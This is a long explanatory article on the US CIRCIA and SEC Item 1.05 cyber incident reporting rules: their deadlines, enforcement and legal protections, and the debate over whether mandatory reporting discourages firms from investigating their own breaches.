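# Cyber incident reporting rules, the fear that they discourage investigation, and what AI incident laws take from them

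## What the two US cyber incident reporting rules require

Cyber incident reporting rules require an organization to tell outsiders, usually a government agency or the public, that someone has broken into or disrupted its computer systems. The United States has dozens of these rules, two of which apply across many industries. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires confidential reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires public companies to tell investors about serious incidents. Companies report these incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which they use to announce major events between regular reports.

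Critics of these rules fear a chilling effect, in which a legal duty discourages lawful and useful conduct. They worry that firms will avoid looking for their own failures and recording them. Legislators have since drafted similar duties for developers of advanced AI, and these have raised the same fear. How serious the effect is depends a good deal on what a firm must report, to whom, and what triggers the deadline.

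### Why Congress stopped relying on volunteers

For years the federal government relied mostly on companies to report cyber incidents voluntarily, but two attacks discredited that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders got into federal agencies and private companies by hiding malicious code in a software update from a maker of network management tools. In May 2021, a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable a victim's systems or data and demand money, led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a fuel line that supplies much of the East Coast. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 added a fear of attacks on American infrastructure, and CIRCIA became law less than three weeks later, on March 15.

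Reporting duties existed before that. In its proposed regulation, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA counts more than three dozen federal ones, on top of data breach laws in all 50 states. Banks reported to bank regulators and nuclear plants to the nuclear regulator, but nobody combined the reports. A Senate committee complained in a December 2021 fact sheet that no single agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure from day to day. If the same group attacked a hospital and a water utility in one week, there might be no one able to connect the two attacks.

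That history explains much of CIRCIA's design. Its main purposes are early warning and the study of attackers' methods, so an agency has to receive many reports quickly. Rules that protect consumers or investors tend to allow more time and often require notice to the people affected.

### Who reports to CISA, and about what

Congress set out the basic reporting duty in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* and left CISA to specify the rest by regulation. CISA published its proposed rule on April 4, 2024. Any details below that are not in the statute come from that proposal, and the final rule may change them.

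The proposal covers any organization in a critical infrastructure sector, such as energy, banking or health care, that is too big to count as a small business under federal size standards. Smaller organizations are covered if they meet a test for their sector. A hospital must have at least 100 beds, a school district 1,000 students, a local government 50,000 residents, and a water system more than 3,300 customers or other users. The proposal also covers companies of any size that sell software that runs with elevated privileges, which gives an intruder wide control once compromised.

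CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations, which it calls covered entities. It expected them to submit 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, an average of less than one each over eleven years. It estimated the cost to industry at $1.4 billion over the period. The largest share is for reading and understanding the rule, followed by record keeping and then the reports themselves.

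A covered entity has to report a "substantial" cyber incident, meaning one that leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or network;
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operational systems and processes;
- a disruption of the firm's ability to do business or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorized access to the firm's systems or nonpublic information by way of a compromised cloud provider, another outside service or data host, or the supply chain.

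The last item is broad because access alone is enough to require a report. One of CISA's examples is an intruder who gets in through the automatic download of a tampered software update, as in the SolarWinds attack, even if there is no sign that any data was taken. The agency would also expect a report when ransomware locks a firm out of its industrial control system, or when a flood of junk traffic keeps a service offline for an extended period. It probably would not expect one when antivirus software quarantines a malicious file before it runs, or when a second login check stops a thief who has tricked one employee out of a password.

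Firms have to report an incident to CISA only if the harm has actually happened. A federal council on incident reporting had drafted a model definition that also included incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" such harm. CISA dropped that part because Congress had required that an impact actually occur. A firm with a worrying but unexplained alert therefore doesn't have to report it to CISA yet.

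An exclusion also covers good-faith work requested by a system's owner. If a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers) accidentally causes an outage, the firm need not report it. The same applies to outside researchers working under a bug bounty program, provided the authorization came before the discovery. If the testers find traces of a real intruder, the ordinary reporting duty applies.

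### CIRCIA's deadlines and the knowledge trigger

The main deadline is 72 hours after the firm "reasonably believes that the covered cyber incident has occurred", and the statute forbids CISA to demand a report any earlier. This is a knowledge trigger, meaning that the duty begins only when the firm knows, believes or determines something. If nobody at the firm notices an attacker, the attacker can be in its network for months before the 72 hours start.

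CISA declined to define "reasonably believes" and conceded that the moment a firm reaches that belief is subjective, but it offered guidance. A firm that loses access to its systems and receives a ransom demand at the same time has a reasonable belief immediately. More often, technicians must first rule out harmless causes or find out how far the damage extends. CISA expects this preliminary analysis to take "hours, not days" and to be done by specialists below the executive level. Several commenters had argued that the clock should start only once a firm has confirmed the incident. CISA disagreed because it considers reasonable belief a much lower threshold than confirmation, and it points out that Congress could have written "confirmation" into the law.

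CISA also expects firms to begin the preliminary analysis as soon as reasonably practicable after they become aware of an incident. This addresses the most obvious way to avoid a reporting duty that depends on what a firm knows, which is to notice something odd and not investigate it. It does less about firms with little ability to detect incidents, since CIRCIA imposes no general duty on firms to monitor their networks.

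The firm submits the report through a web form. It describes the affected systems, the dates, the weakness that the attacker exploited and the methods used, and attaches a copy of any malicious software it has. It must also describe its own defenses, and CISA plans to ask which security controls failed or were missing. A company's lawyers might not want that answer in writing. If the firm doesn't yet know an answer, it can generally write "unknown at this time" in a first report.

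The statute then requires the firm to file supplemental reports "promptly", which CISA reads in its ordinary sense of without delay. The firm must file one when it can answer a required question it had left open, or when it finds that an earlier report was materially wrong or incomplete. This duty lasts until the firm notifies CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. Firms can use the same form to tell CISA that a reported incident turned out not to qualify.

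Ransom payments have a shorter deadline of 24 hours. CISA would count from the moment the firm, or a middleman paying on its behalf, sends the money, because a firm can establish that time more easily than the time of receipt. The duty applies even if the attack was too small to need a report of its own. However, a firm that pays within its 72-hour window for reporting an incident may cover the incident and the payment in a joint report, due when the 72 hours end.

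Firms must also keep evidence from the day of the reasonable belief or the payment until at least two years after the last required report. This includes logs, malware samples, messages exchanged with the attackers and "any forensic or other reports concerning the incident", whether staff or an outside company wrote them. Firms do not have to create records they don't already possess, so they can choose not to commission a written forensic report, but they must keep any they have. This could discourage firms from commissioning reports, although letting firms destroy them would also leave no report to use.

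### What happens to a firm that stays silent

CIRCIA gives CISA no power to fine a firm for a late or missing report. The law's enforcement provisions are mostly meant to get the missing information. If CISA's director has reason to believe, from press coverage or the government's own information, that a firm has not reported an incident, the director can send the firm a request for information. If the firm does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena but may not delegate that decision. If the firm ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal district court. A judge can then punish continued refusal as contempt.

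Before using these powers, the director has to consider how hard it was to tell whether a reportable incident had occurred, a concession to firms that were honestly unsure. State and local governments must report but are exempt from all of these enforcement steps. CISA can also refer federal contractors for suspension or debarment from government work, and anyone who knowingly and willfully files a materially false report risks criminal penalties. Firms have a reason to answer early, because Congress gave legal protections to reports and to answers to the first request, but not to anything a firm hands over only under subpoena.

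### The SEC's rule: tell investors

Item 1.05 has a different audience. The SEC (2023) adopted it to "enhance and standardize" what public companies disclose about cybersecurity. The commissioners approved it 3–2, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*. Companies had to start reporting in December 2023, or in June 2024 if they were small.

A company that discovers an incident must first decide whether it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably consider it in deciding how to invest or vote. The SEC sets no fixed number of days for this decision but requires the company to make it "without unreasonable delay". If the company decides the incident is material, it has four business days from that decision to file the Form 8-K. Time spent investigating and deliberating before the decision does not count toward the four days.

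This judgment differs in kind from the one CIRCIA requires. A technician can say whether an intruder has disabled a server, but whether investors would care depends on revenue, customers, lawsuits and reputation, so executives and lawyers tend to decide. They must also consider future effects. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*, the filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact or "reasonably likely" impact on the company, including its finances. Companies also cannot always judge each event alone. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* explains that the SEC's definition of an incident includes a series of related unauthorized occurrences, so several intrusions that look minor individually may be material together.

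If the company does not yet have some of the required facts, it must say so in the filing and amend it later. The company can leave out technical details of its response or its weaknesses if publishing them would hinder the repair.

Because publication can still do harm while an attack is going on, the SEC rule lets the Attorney General delay a filing by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, for national security only. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* predicted that the Attorney General would use this power only in exceptional cases, which would leave most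 companies publishing on the normal schedule whether or not they had contained the attack. CIRCIA has no matching delay. Its reports are confidential, and a firm already working with the police or the FBI must still report to CISA on time.

### Where both rules stand

Item 1.05 is in force, but CIRCIA's reporting duties have not started. Under the statute, they start on dates that CISA sets in its final rule, which it has not yet issued. Congress wanted the rule within 18 months of the proposal, by October 2025, but CISA missed that date. SC Media reported that by July 2026 CISA was aiming for September, after delays that included a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

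At the start of October 2026, the final draft went to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major regulations. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the draft was still there on November 10. No announcement of its publication had appeared by early December.

The draft is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the rule has become narrower. CISA held town halls in June 2026 as part of talks with industry about refining the proposal, and the rule may now cover fewer firms or incidents. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), could not say how much CISA had changed, and it still listed the range of covered entities and reportable incidents among the points that companies might want to raise with the White House. The clearest official hint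 about the changes came from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

The SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules, and banking groups have petitioned against Item 1.05. The SEC's November disclosure proposal (SEC, 2026) deals with executive and director pay. As of early December, there was no sign of a proposal to change Item 1.05.

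### One attack, three clocks

Suppose CISA's proposal were already in force. At 09:00 on Monday, technicians at a hypothetical publicly traded hospital company find patient records encrypted and a ransom note on the screen. The company pays the ransom on Tuesday afternoon. On Thursday, its executives conclude that the attack is material.

| Event | What starts the clock | What the company owes | Due |
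|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | Incident report to CISA | Thursday, 09:00 |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Payment of the ransom | Ransom payment report to CISA | Wednesday, 15:00 |
| Thursday | Finding that the incident is material | Public Form 8-K | The next Wednesday |

The Wednesday 15:00 deadline applies only if the company reports the payment separately or has already filed its incident report. Otherwise, because it paid within 72 hours of forming its belief, it could report the incident and the payment together by Thursday at 09:00. The four business days for the Form 8-K are Friday, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, provided none is a public holiday.

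Only the deadline for reporting a ransom payment starts with an event that anyone could date from a bank record or a cryptocurrency ledger. The other two start with the company's own judgment. A ransom note leaves little room for judgment about whether an incident has occurred, though it leaves some about whether the incident is material. With a quiet data theft, the first sign may be a strange login at 3 a.m. that has several innocent explanations, and how soon the company comes to believe it was a theft depends on how hard it investigates.

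## The dispute over whether mandatory reporting discourages investigation

Under either rule, a company that finds out less has less to report, and critics fear that some companies will therefore investigate less. They usually also complain that a report exposes the company to lawsuits and penalties, and that the deadlines make it report before it understands the attack. Legal protection would help with the lawsuits and a later deadline would give the company more time, but a company with both could still prefer to investigate less.

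### Who gets to read the report

In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. One of them was the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), and SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) gives their six grounds:

- public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting, which exists to protect critical infrastructure and warn other potential victims;
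- the procedure for delaying a disclosure is complex and narrow, and interferes with incident response and police work;
- companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones;
- ransomware criminals use the requirement for extortion;
- early disclosure can worsen a company's insurance and liability position;
- the requirement "risks chilling candid internal communications and routine information sharing".

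The same banks accept a duty to report to the government. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, another of the five associations, testified at a May 2024 hearing on CISA's proposal that the institute's members had supported CIRCIA in Congress (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Surveying CIRCIA*, 2025). She objected to the SEC's rule because it requires companies to disclose an attack publicly while CISA is still trying to warn other potential victims in confidence. The five associations praised CIRCIA's confidentiality and liability protections in a letter to the SEC (SIFMA, *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026).

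The two sides differ partly over who should read the report. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that backed mandatory reporting, said in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that confidential sharing gives defenders technical detail, while public disclosure lets investors judge how well a company manages risk. He said the banks treat the two as substitutes when they are complementary. Some of CIRCIA's supporters side with the banks on the SEC's rule. At the hearing, Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, defended mandatory reports to CISA but called the SEC's rule "unworkable".

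One argument for mandatory reporting is that companies report few incidents voluntarily. P'ng (2025), in the Georgetown law journal article *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*, gives the example of the Hive ransomware group, which attacked more than 1,500 organizations. The FBI obtained Hive's list of victims and found that only about 20% had reported to law enforcement. P'ng would extend mandatory reporting to all organizations, public and private, and have reports go to both the FBI and CISA. He compares this to infectious disease reporting, where a report of one case can help protect others from infection.

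The Hive figure is good evidence that voluntary reporting fails. It is little evidence on whether mandatory reporting discourages investigation, because ransomware victims generally know they have been attacked. P'ng also attributes much of the underreporting to fear of public disclosure and damaged reputations, which is consistent with the banks' preference for confidential reports.

### Liability

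The banks complain that a company must "lock in" public statements about an attack while the facts are still changing. SIFMA warned in a 2026 letter that shareholders' lawyers can use an early filing in a class action, and that insurers can use it to deny coverage by arguing that the company already knew of the risk. If the company later sells securities using documents that incorporate the filing, it can face strict liability for errors, which means investors need not prove carelessness.

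The SEC alarmed security officers most when it sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. A tampered SolarWinds software update had spread the attack discovered in 2020. The SEC accused the company and Brown of defrauding investors by overstating the company's security and understating its known risks. Its complaint quoted internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access arrangements "not very secure". Engineers at other companies might well conclude that it is safer not to write such concerns down.

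In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. The court also rejected the SEC's argument that a law on internal accounting controls covered the company's cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Dissenting Commissioners Criticize SEC's Latest Cybersecurity Disclosure Cases*. A fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website survived. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims against both SolarWinds and Brown, on terms that prevent it from bringing them again.

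In October 2024, the SEC charged four other companies whose systems the same hackers had breached. According to Wiley Rein, the SEC found that each had "negligently minimized" the incident in its public disclosures. Two of the five commissioners dissented, saying the SEC should treat such companies as victims of a crime.

These cases show that internal documents can end up in a complaint, but they are weak evidence against Item 1.05. They concerned statements made before the rule took effect and were brought under older laws that would remain if it were repealed. The banks argue that those laws already require companies to disclose material incidents. Their preferred alternative, a voluntary report under Item 8.01 of the same form, is also a filed document and carries much the same liability. Repeal would mainly let companies wait until they were surer of their facts, which means that much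 of the objection over liability is about how quickly companies must report.

The SEC had partly answered the complaint in its 2023 release, which protects companies from claims under its main antifraud rule for missing the Item 1.05 deadline, but not for making false statements. Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), which three other groups joined, replies that the hack, not the disclosure, causes the harm. It also cites a security officer's finding that the rule had led to no lawsuits by February 2025, but that was only 14 months after the rule took effect, too soon to show much. The banks also ask that, if Item 1.05 stays, the SEC confirm that the legal protection for forward-looking statements covers companies' predictions about an incident.

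CIRCIA raises a narrower liability problem, because a firm loses its legal protection when CISA issues it a subpoena. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy technology company OpenPolicy, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that stakeholders feared "the chilling effect of expanded liability". She wanted good-faith disagreements about how much information a firm owes to go through a resolution procedure before CISA issues a subpoena.

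### Speed

At the same hearing, Hogsett said CISA's proposal would require "sweeping investigative findings" that are typically not available until weeks or months after an incident. Her examples included a timeline of a compromised system's communications with other systems. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies, said the early days of an attack are "not a good time to be spending on compliance burdens". One of the institute's larger members expected to file at least 600 reports a month, or about 65,000 by 2033, which is almost a third of the total CISA expects from all covered organizations.

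Some of the industry's numbers look inflated. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a broadband association, based his estimate of 200,000 reports a year on a company that faces 6,000 attacks a month, but the proposed rule would not require reports of attacks that do no substantial harm. Supporters of the law still conceded part of the industry's argument. Yvette Clarke, who led CIRCIA through the House, told the witnesses that "we did not intend to subject everyone or every incident to reporting". She asked CISA to refine the rule's scope but did not question the 72-hour reporting deadline.

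The SEC's deadline draws a different complaint because attackers can read the filings. SIFMA argues in its letter that four business days give agencies too little time to warn others before the filing alerts the attackers. The SEC answered in its 2023 release that the four days do not include the time a company spends deciding whether an incident is material. It had first proposed that companies decide this "as soon as reasonably practicable". Commenters objected that this would push companies to conclusions on too little information, so the SEC changed the wording to "without unreasonable delay". It also reduced the detail required in filings.

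Consumer Reports adds that waiting for a full repair could keep investors uninformed for most of a year, since IBM put the average time to contain a breach at 258 days. Dalton told American Banker that calling the filings a roadmap for attackers is "a stretch", because companies don't have to name the weakness the attacker used. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America replied that even a filing without technical detail can alert automated AI tools to a vulnerable bank. The article cites studies against her claim, but they date from 2024 and January 2025, too early to show what attackers' tools can do now.

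In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV reported its own victim, the lending software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the group's attack. The company had missed no deadline, because Item 1.05 did not take effect until December. The banks still treat the episode as proof that criminals can use the rule against their victims, and SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) calls AlphV's report unprecedented.

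Consumer Reports doubts that the threat gives attackers much leverage. If an incident is immaterial, the company doesn't have to file, and if it is material, the company must disclose it anyway. This reasoning leaves out the days when a company is still deciding whether an incident is material, when an accusation of delay could do real damage. Erez Liebermann, a lawyer who defends companies in such matters, told American Banker that attackers have explicitly cited the SEC's requirements in ransom talks. Attackers do use the tactic, then, although his account does not show that any victim paid more because of it.

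Uncertainty about the rule also led to muddled filings. In the rule's first six months, according to Consumer Reports, 17 companies filed under Item 1.05 and nine under other items such as 8.01. Some used Item 1.05 before deciding whether the incident was material, or while saying they expected no material impact. In May 2024 a senior SEC official told companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. Over the next two years, 29 companies used Item 1.05 and 50 used the voluntary route, according to a law firm's count that American Banker reported.

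The banks say the shift shows that a separate item is unnecessary, while Consumer Reports says the guidance largely cleared up the confusion. The numbers fit the second reading better, since companies moved to the item that the SEC had recommended for undecided and immaterial incidents. It is still unclear whether an incident can be material without having a material impact, a question the banks raise in their 2026 letter. The early filings also suggest that fear of the SEC led some companies to report too much, though the same fear could still have discouraged others from investigating fully.

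### Discouraged investigation

SIFMA's press release contains the banks' plainest statement of the chilling effect: "employees may hesitate to report or discuss cyber risks internally". Employees may fear that someone will later treat their words as evidence that the incident was material, or use them in a lawsuit. As some support for this, the petition reports that SEC enforcement staff have recently asked companies for "extensive records of all communications about the incident", according to InvestmentNews' *Rethink cybersecurity disclosure rule, SIFMA urges SEC* (2025). An analyst's early message that "this looks really bad" may prove wrong within hours, but it stays on record and could later suggest that the company took too long to decide whether the incident was material.

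Consumer Reports responds by citing a June 2024 clarification by Erik Gerding (2024), then head of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures. He wrote that nothing in Item 1.05 prohibits a company from privately discussing an incident with vendors, customers or other companies at risk. This addresses sharing outside the company, but does little to reassure an employee who worries about how the SEC will interpret an internal message.

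The SEC came closer to addressing the problem in its 2023 release, where it warned that a company delays unreasonably if it revises its procedures to put off deciding whether an incident is material, for example by changing the criteria for telling management about it. But to enforce this, the SEC would have to examine internal records, and the banks say such examination makes employees guarded.

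The banks' claim is mostly about candor, not about companies choosing not to investigate. The banks have not pressed this claim hard, and internal communication is not among the points their 2026 letter emphasizes against Item 1.05. In their 2024 testimony, Hogsett and Aaronson worried mainly about time, since people who are filling in forms cannot also hunt for intruders. A narrower form or more staff would ease that problem, but neither would help with a company that prefers not to investigate.

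### When it pays a company not to look

An example with invented numbers shows when a company would choose not to investigate. Suppose its technicians notice something odd. An inquiry costs $0.1m and has a 20% chance of finding a reportable breach. If it finds one, early containment saves the company $2m, but the company must then report the breach and bear the cost of legal fees, lawsuits and lost customers. The expected value of the inquiry is 20% of the difference between the $2m saving and the cost of reporting, minus the $0.1m for the inquiry.

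| Situation | Value of looking, compared with not looking |
|---|---|
| No duty to report | +$0.3m |
| Reporting costs $1m | +$0.1m |
| Reporting costs $2m | −$0.1m |
| Reporting costs $2m, and not looking carries an expected penalty of $0.15m | +$0.05m |
| Reporting costs $2m, but half of all missed breaches come to light anyway | +$0.1m |

If a report costs $1m, the duty to report makes investigating less attractive, but the company still investigates. At $2m, the cost of reporting cancels the whole benefit of containment, so the company does better to ignore the oddity. Any problem then goes unfixed, and the government doesn't hear about it. The company breaks even at $1.5m, so anything that brings the cost of a report below that makes investigating worthwhile again. So does an expected penalty of more than $0.1m for not investigating, such as a 10% chance of a $1.5m fine.

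The last row matters because many breaches don't stay hidden. If the attacker is likely to announce the breach or publish the stolen data, the company will probably have to report sooner or later, so it gains little by not investigating. Companies are most tempted not to investigate quiet intrusions, such as espionage, which may never come to light otherwise.

Regulators also have to penalize companies that fail to investigate. Suppose that reporting costs $2m and that regulators punish only companies that know of a breach and hide it. Without enforcement, the company's best choice is to investigate, contain any breach and tell nobody, which is worth $0.3m. If hiding a breach carries an expected penalty of more than $1.5m, that choice loses money too, so the company stops investigating and no longer finds the breaches it would have contained in secret.

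A regulator may be unable to tell these two companies apart. Laube and Böhme modeled this problem in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (2016). In their model, firms have little reason to report breaches on their own, so the regulator audits them and punishes those that do not comply. An audit cannot establish whether a firm concealed a breach or never knew of it. A heavy penalty therefore also punishes firms that were unaware of a breach, while a light one gives firms that know of a breach little reason to report it. Even with optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, Laube and Böhme found that it may be hard to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

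In Laube and Böhme's models, reporting duties do not always reduce investigation. Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), models firms under such a duty and finds that they spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. But firms may shift money from detection to prevention, depending on how the regulator enforces the duty. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether reporting duties increase or reduce investigation.

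*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) summarizes an earlier version of Laube and Böhme's breach-reporting model, in which enforced reporting benefits society only under certain conditions. These include low disclosure costs and firms whose security depends heavily on one another's. Critical infrastructure firms often depend on one another in this way. A confidential report to CISA should also be cheaper for a company than an announcement to its investors, provided that regulators and opposing lawyers do not obtain the report.

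## What the legal protections cover and whether they work

In CIRCIA, Congress tried to ensure that reporting to CISA would not worsen a firm's legal position. The protections are in one section of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, and mostly cover the report itself. The firm gets no immunity for the attack or for any carelessness that let it happen.

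### Secrecy and privilege

CIRCIA exempts incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and from similar state, local and tribal laws. CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares what it learned with other companies or the public. Federal officials may use a report only for listed purposes, such as countering a cyber threat, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and prosecuting the attackers.

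Secrecy may be the most valuable protection in CIRCIA, since people can't sue over a breach they don't know about. But a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can still learn of the attack from customers, the attackers, or a notice that another law requires. Secrecy therefore helps most with incidents that no other law makes public, such as an intrusion into the control systems of a privately owned utility. It helps much less when a hospital loses patient records, because the hospital has to tell the patients anyway.

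CIRCIA also preserves privilege, which lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers and work prepared for litigation from the other side in a lawsuit. A company can lose privilege by showing a privileged document to an outsider, but under CIRCIA it does not lose it by giving information to CISA. A plaintiff can still argue that the document was never privileged, or that the company lost the privilege by showing it to someone else, such as an insurer.

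### What regulators may do with a report

The regulatory-use bar stops federal, state, local and tribal governments from using a report to regulate or punish the firm that filed it. It applies only to information a government obtained "solely" through the report to CISA. A regulator that learns the same facts from its own inspection, its own reporting rule or a newspaper can act on them. In its proposed rule, CISA (2024) adds that the bar does not cover a report filed with another agency, even if that agency shares it with CISA. Regulators may also use reports filed with CISA when they write new cybersecurity rules.

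The bar does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets firms meet its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, already has the companies it regulates report cyber incidents to CISA, and it may use those reports for regulatory purposes.

Companies want one report to satisfy every agency, and the White House has said that the final rule will fit better with existing requirements. But each regulator that accepts the CISA report in place of its own gains the right to use it against the firm, which companies also want to avoid. The firm would have had to report to that regulator anyway, though perhaps in less detail, since CISA plans to ask which security controls failed.

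### What plaintiffs can still obtain

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit based solely on the filing of a report. This would block a business partner's claim that a firm broke a confidentiality agreement by telling CISA about an attack on a shared system. Patients could still sue a hospital for losing their records, because their claim is about the loss. CISA states that firms remain liable for the underlying incident where there is a separate legal basis, such as a violation of state consumer protection law.

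The evidence bar matters more in such a case. It keeps the report out of evidence and out of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. It also covers any record "created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". The bar applies in every court and regulatory proceeding in the country, but CISA says it covers a narrow range of materials. The facts in a report remain usable. For example, prosecutors could not attach the report to a warrant application, but they could put the same facts in the application.

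Suppose that patients sue the hypothetical hospital company whose records were encrypted on a Monday morning:

| Item | Can the patients' lawyers obtain it? |
|---|---|
| The report to CISA and its drafts | No |
| An email asking a technician to confirm a date for the report | No |
| Server logs and the ransom note | Yes |
| A technician's testimony about the attack | Yes |
| An outside company's forensic report on the attack | Yes, unless it is privileged |
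| The Form 8-K | It is already public |

The forensic report is likely to matter most, because it explains what went wrong and often who could have prevented it. CISA says such a report stays open to discovery even if staff used it to fill in the CISA form, because its purpose was to investigate the incident. CIRCIA also requires the company to preserve the report and its logs. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to put what CISA needs into documents made only for CISA, and to write down little else.

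### What a firm loses by waiting for a subpoena

The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* lets CISA's director pass a firm's answer to the Attorney General or a federal regulator if the firm gave it only under subpoena. They can then use it to prosecute or penalize the firm. CISA also proposes to withhold all the other protections from subpoenaed answers, including the freedom-of-information exemption and the bar on using them as evidence. It hopes this will encourage firms to respond earlier.

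A firm that reports on time can also be subpoenaed. CISA interprets its power to request information as covering deficient reports as well as missing ones, so a dispute about how much detail the firm owes could escalate from a request to a subpoena. The firm would have seven days to ask the director to withdraw a subpoena, but could not appeal the initial request. Amit Elazari therefore wanted a way to resolve good-faith disagreements first. CISA would not treat a statement as false if the firm reasonably believed it at the time and later corrected it. A deliberately false report would get no protection and could bring up to five years in prison.

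Firms that are unsure whether an incident must be reported can also report it to CISA voluntarily, and CIRCIA gives voluntary reports the same protections as mandatory ones. This helps a firm that has investigated and found something ambiguous, but it does little to reassure a firm that fears the records an investigation would create.

### The SEC's narrower relief

An Item 1.05 filing has none of these protections, because it is public. If a company misses the filing deadline, the SEC's safe harbor protects it only from claims under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, the main federal bans on securities fraud. The SEC can still enforce the filing requirement.

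Filing late does not, however, make a company ineligible to use Form S-3, a short registration form that lets established companies sell new securities quickly. The SEC considered loss of eligibility "unduly severe" given the circumstances in which companies would be filing.

Commenters had asked for more protection. Some wanted companies to "furnish" the information, which carries less liability than filing it. The SEC refused because it thought the liability would make the disclosures more accurate. It also rejected a safe harbor for the time a company takes to decide whether an incident is material, saying a company could show good faith by following its normal internal procedures. This gives companies a reason to set up sound procedures before an attack. But the SEC told companies to resolve any doubt about whether information is important in favor of investors.

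The SEC's rule limits how much a public company benefits from reporting confidentially to CISA. The SEC could not use the CISA report against the company, but it could still ask for the company's internal messages about the same attack.

### What happened when another set of protections lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share technical threat information with the government or each other. It exempts that information from freedom-of-information laws and limits companies' liability and loss of privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Congress let the statute expire on September 30, 2025, which created a rare chance to see what companies do when such protections disappear.

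Congress revived the law on November 12, 2025, but only until January 30, 2026. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to September 30. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes that extension as retroactive to the original expiration. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

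Another lapse is possible. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the House version of the annual defense bill contained a ten-year extension but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to support a long extension without new limits on government efforts to influence online speech. There was no sign of a further extension by early December.

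Accounts differ on how much the lapse reduced sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting or expanding their sharing. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organizations had stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026).

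Daniel's members had already committed to sharing, so they were among the least likely to stop. Calderone did not name the organizations he meant. Both accounts can be true if legal protection matters more to cautious organizations than to committed ones. Neither is much evidence about incident reports, though, because a company that shares the address of a malicious server is describing the attacker, while a CIRCIA report also describes the company's own failures.

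### How courts opened forensic reports to plaintiffs

Disputes over privilege provide better evidence of how companies treat their own failures. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the forensic investigators, hoping to make the findings privileged. Courts then have to decide whether the investigation mainly served a legal purpose or an ordinary business one, and most serve both.

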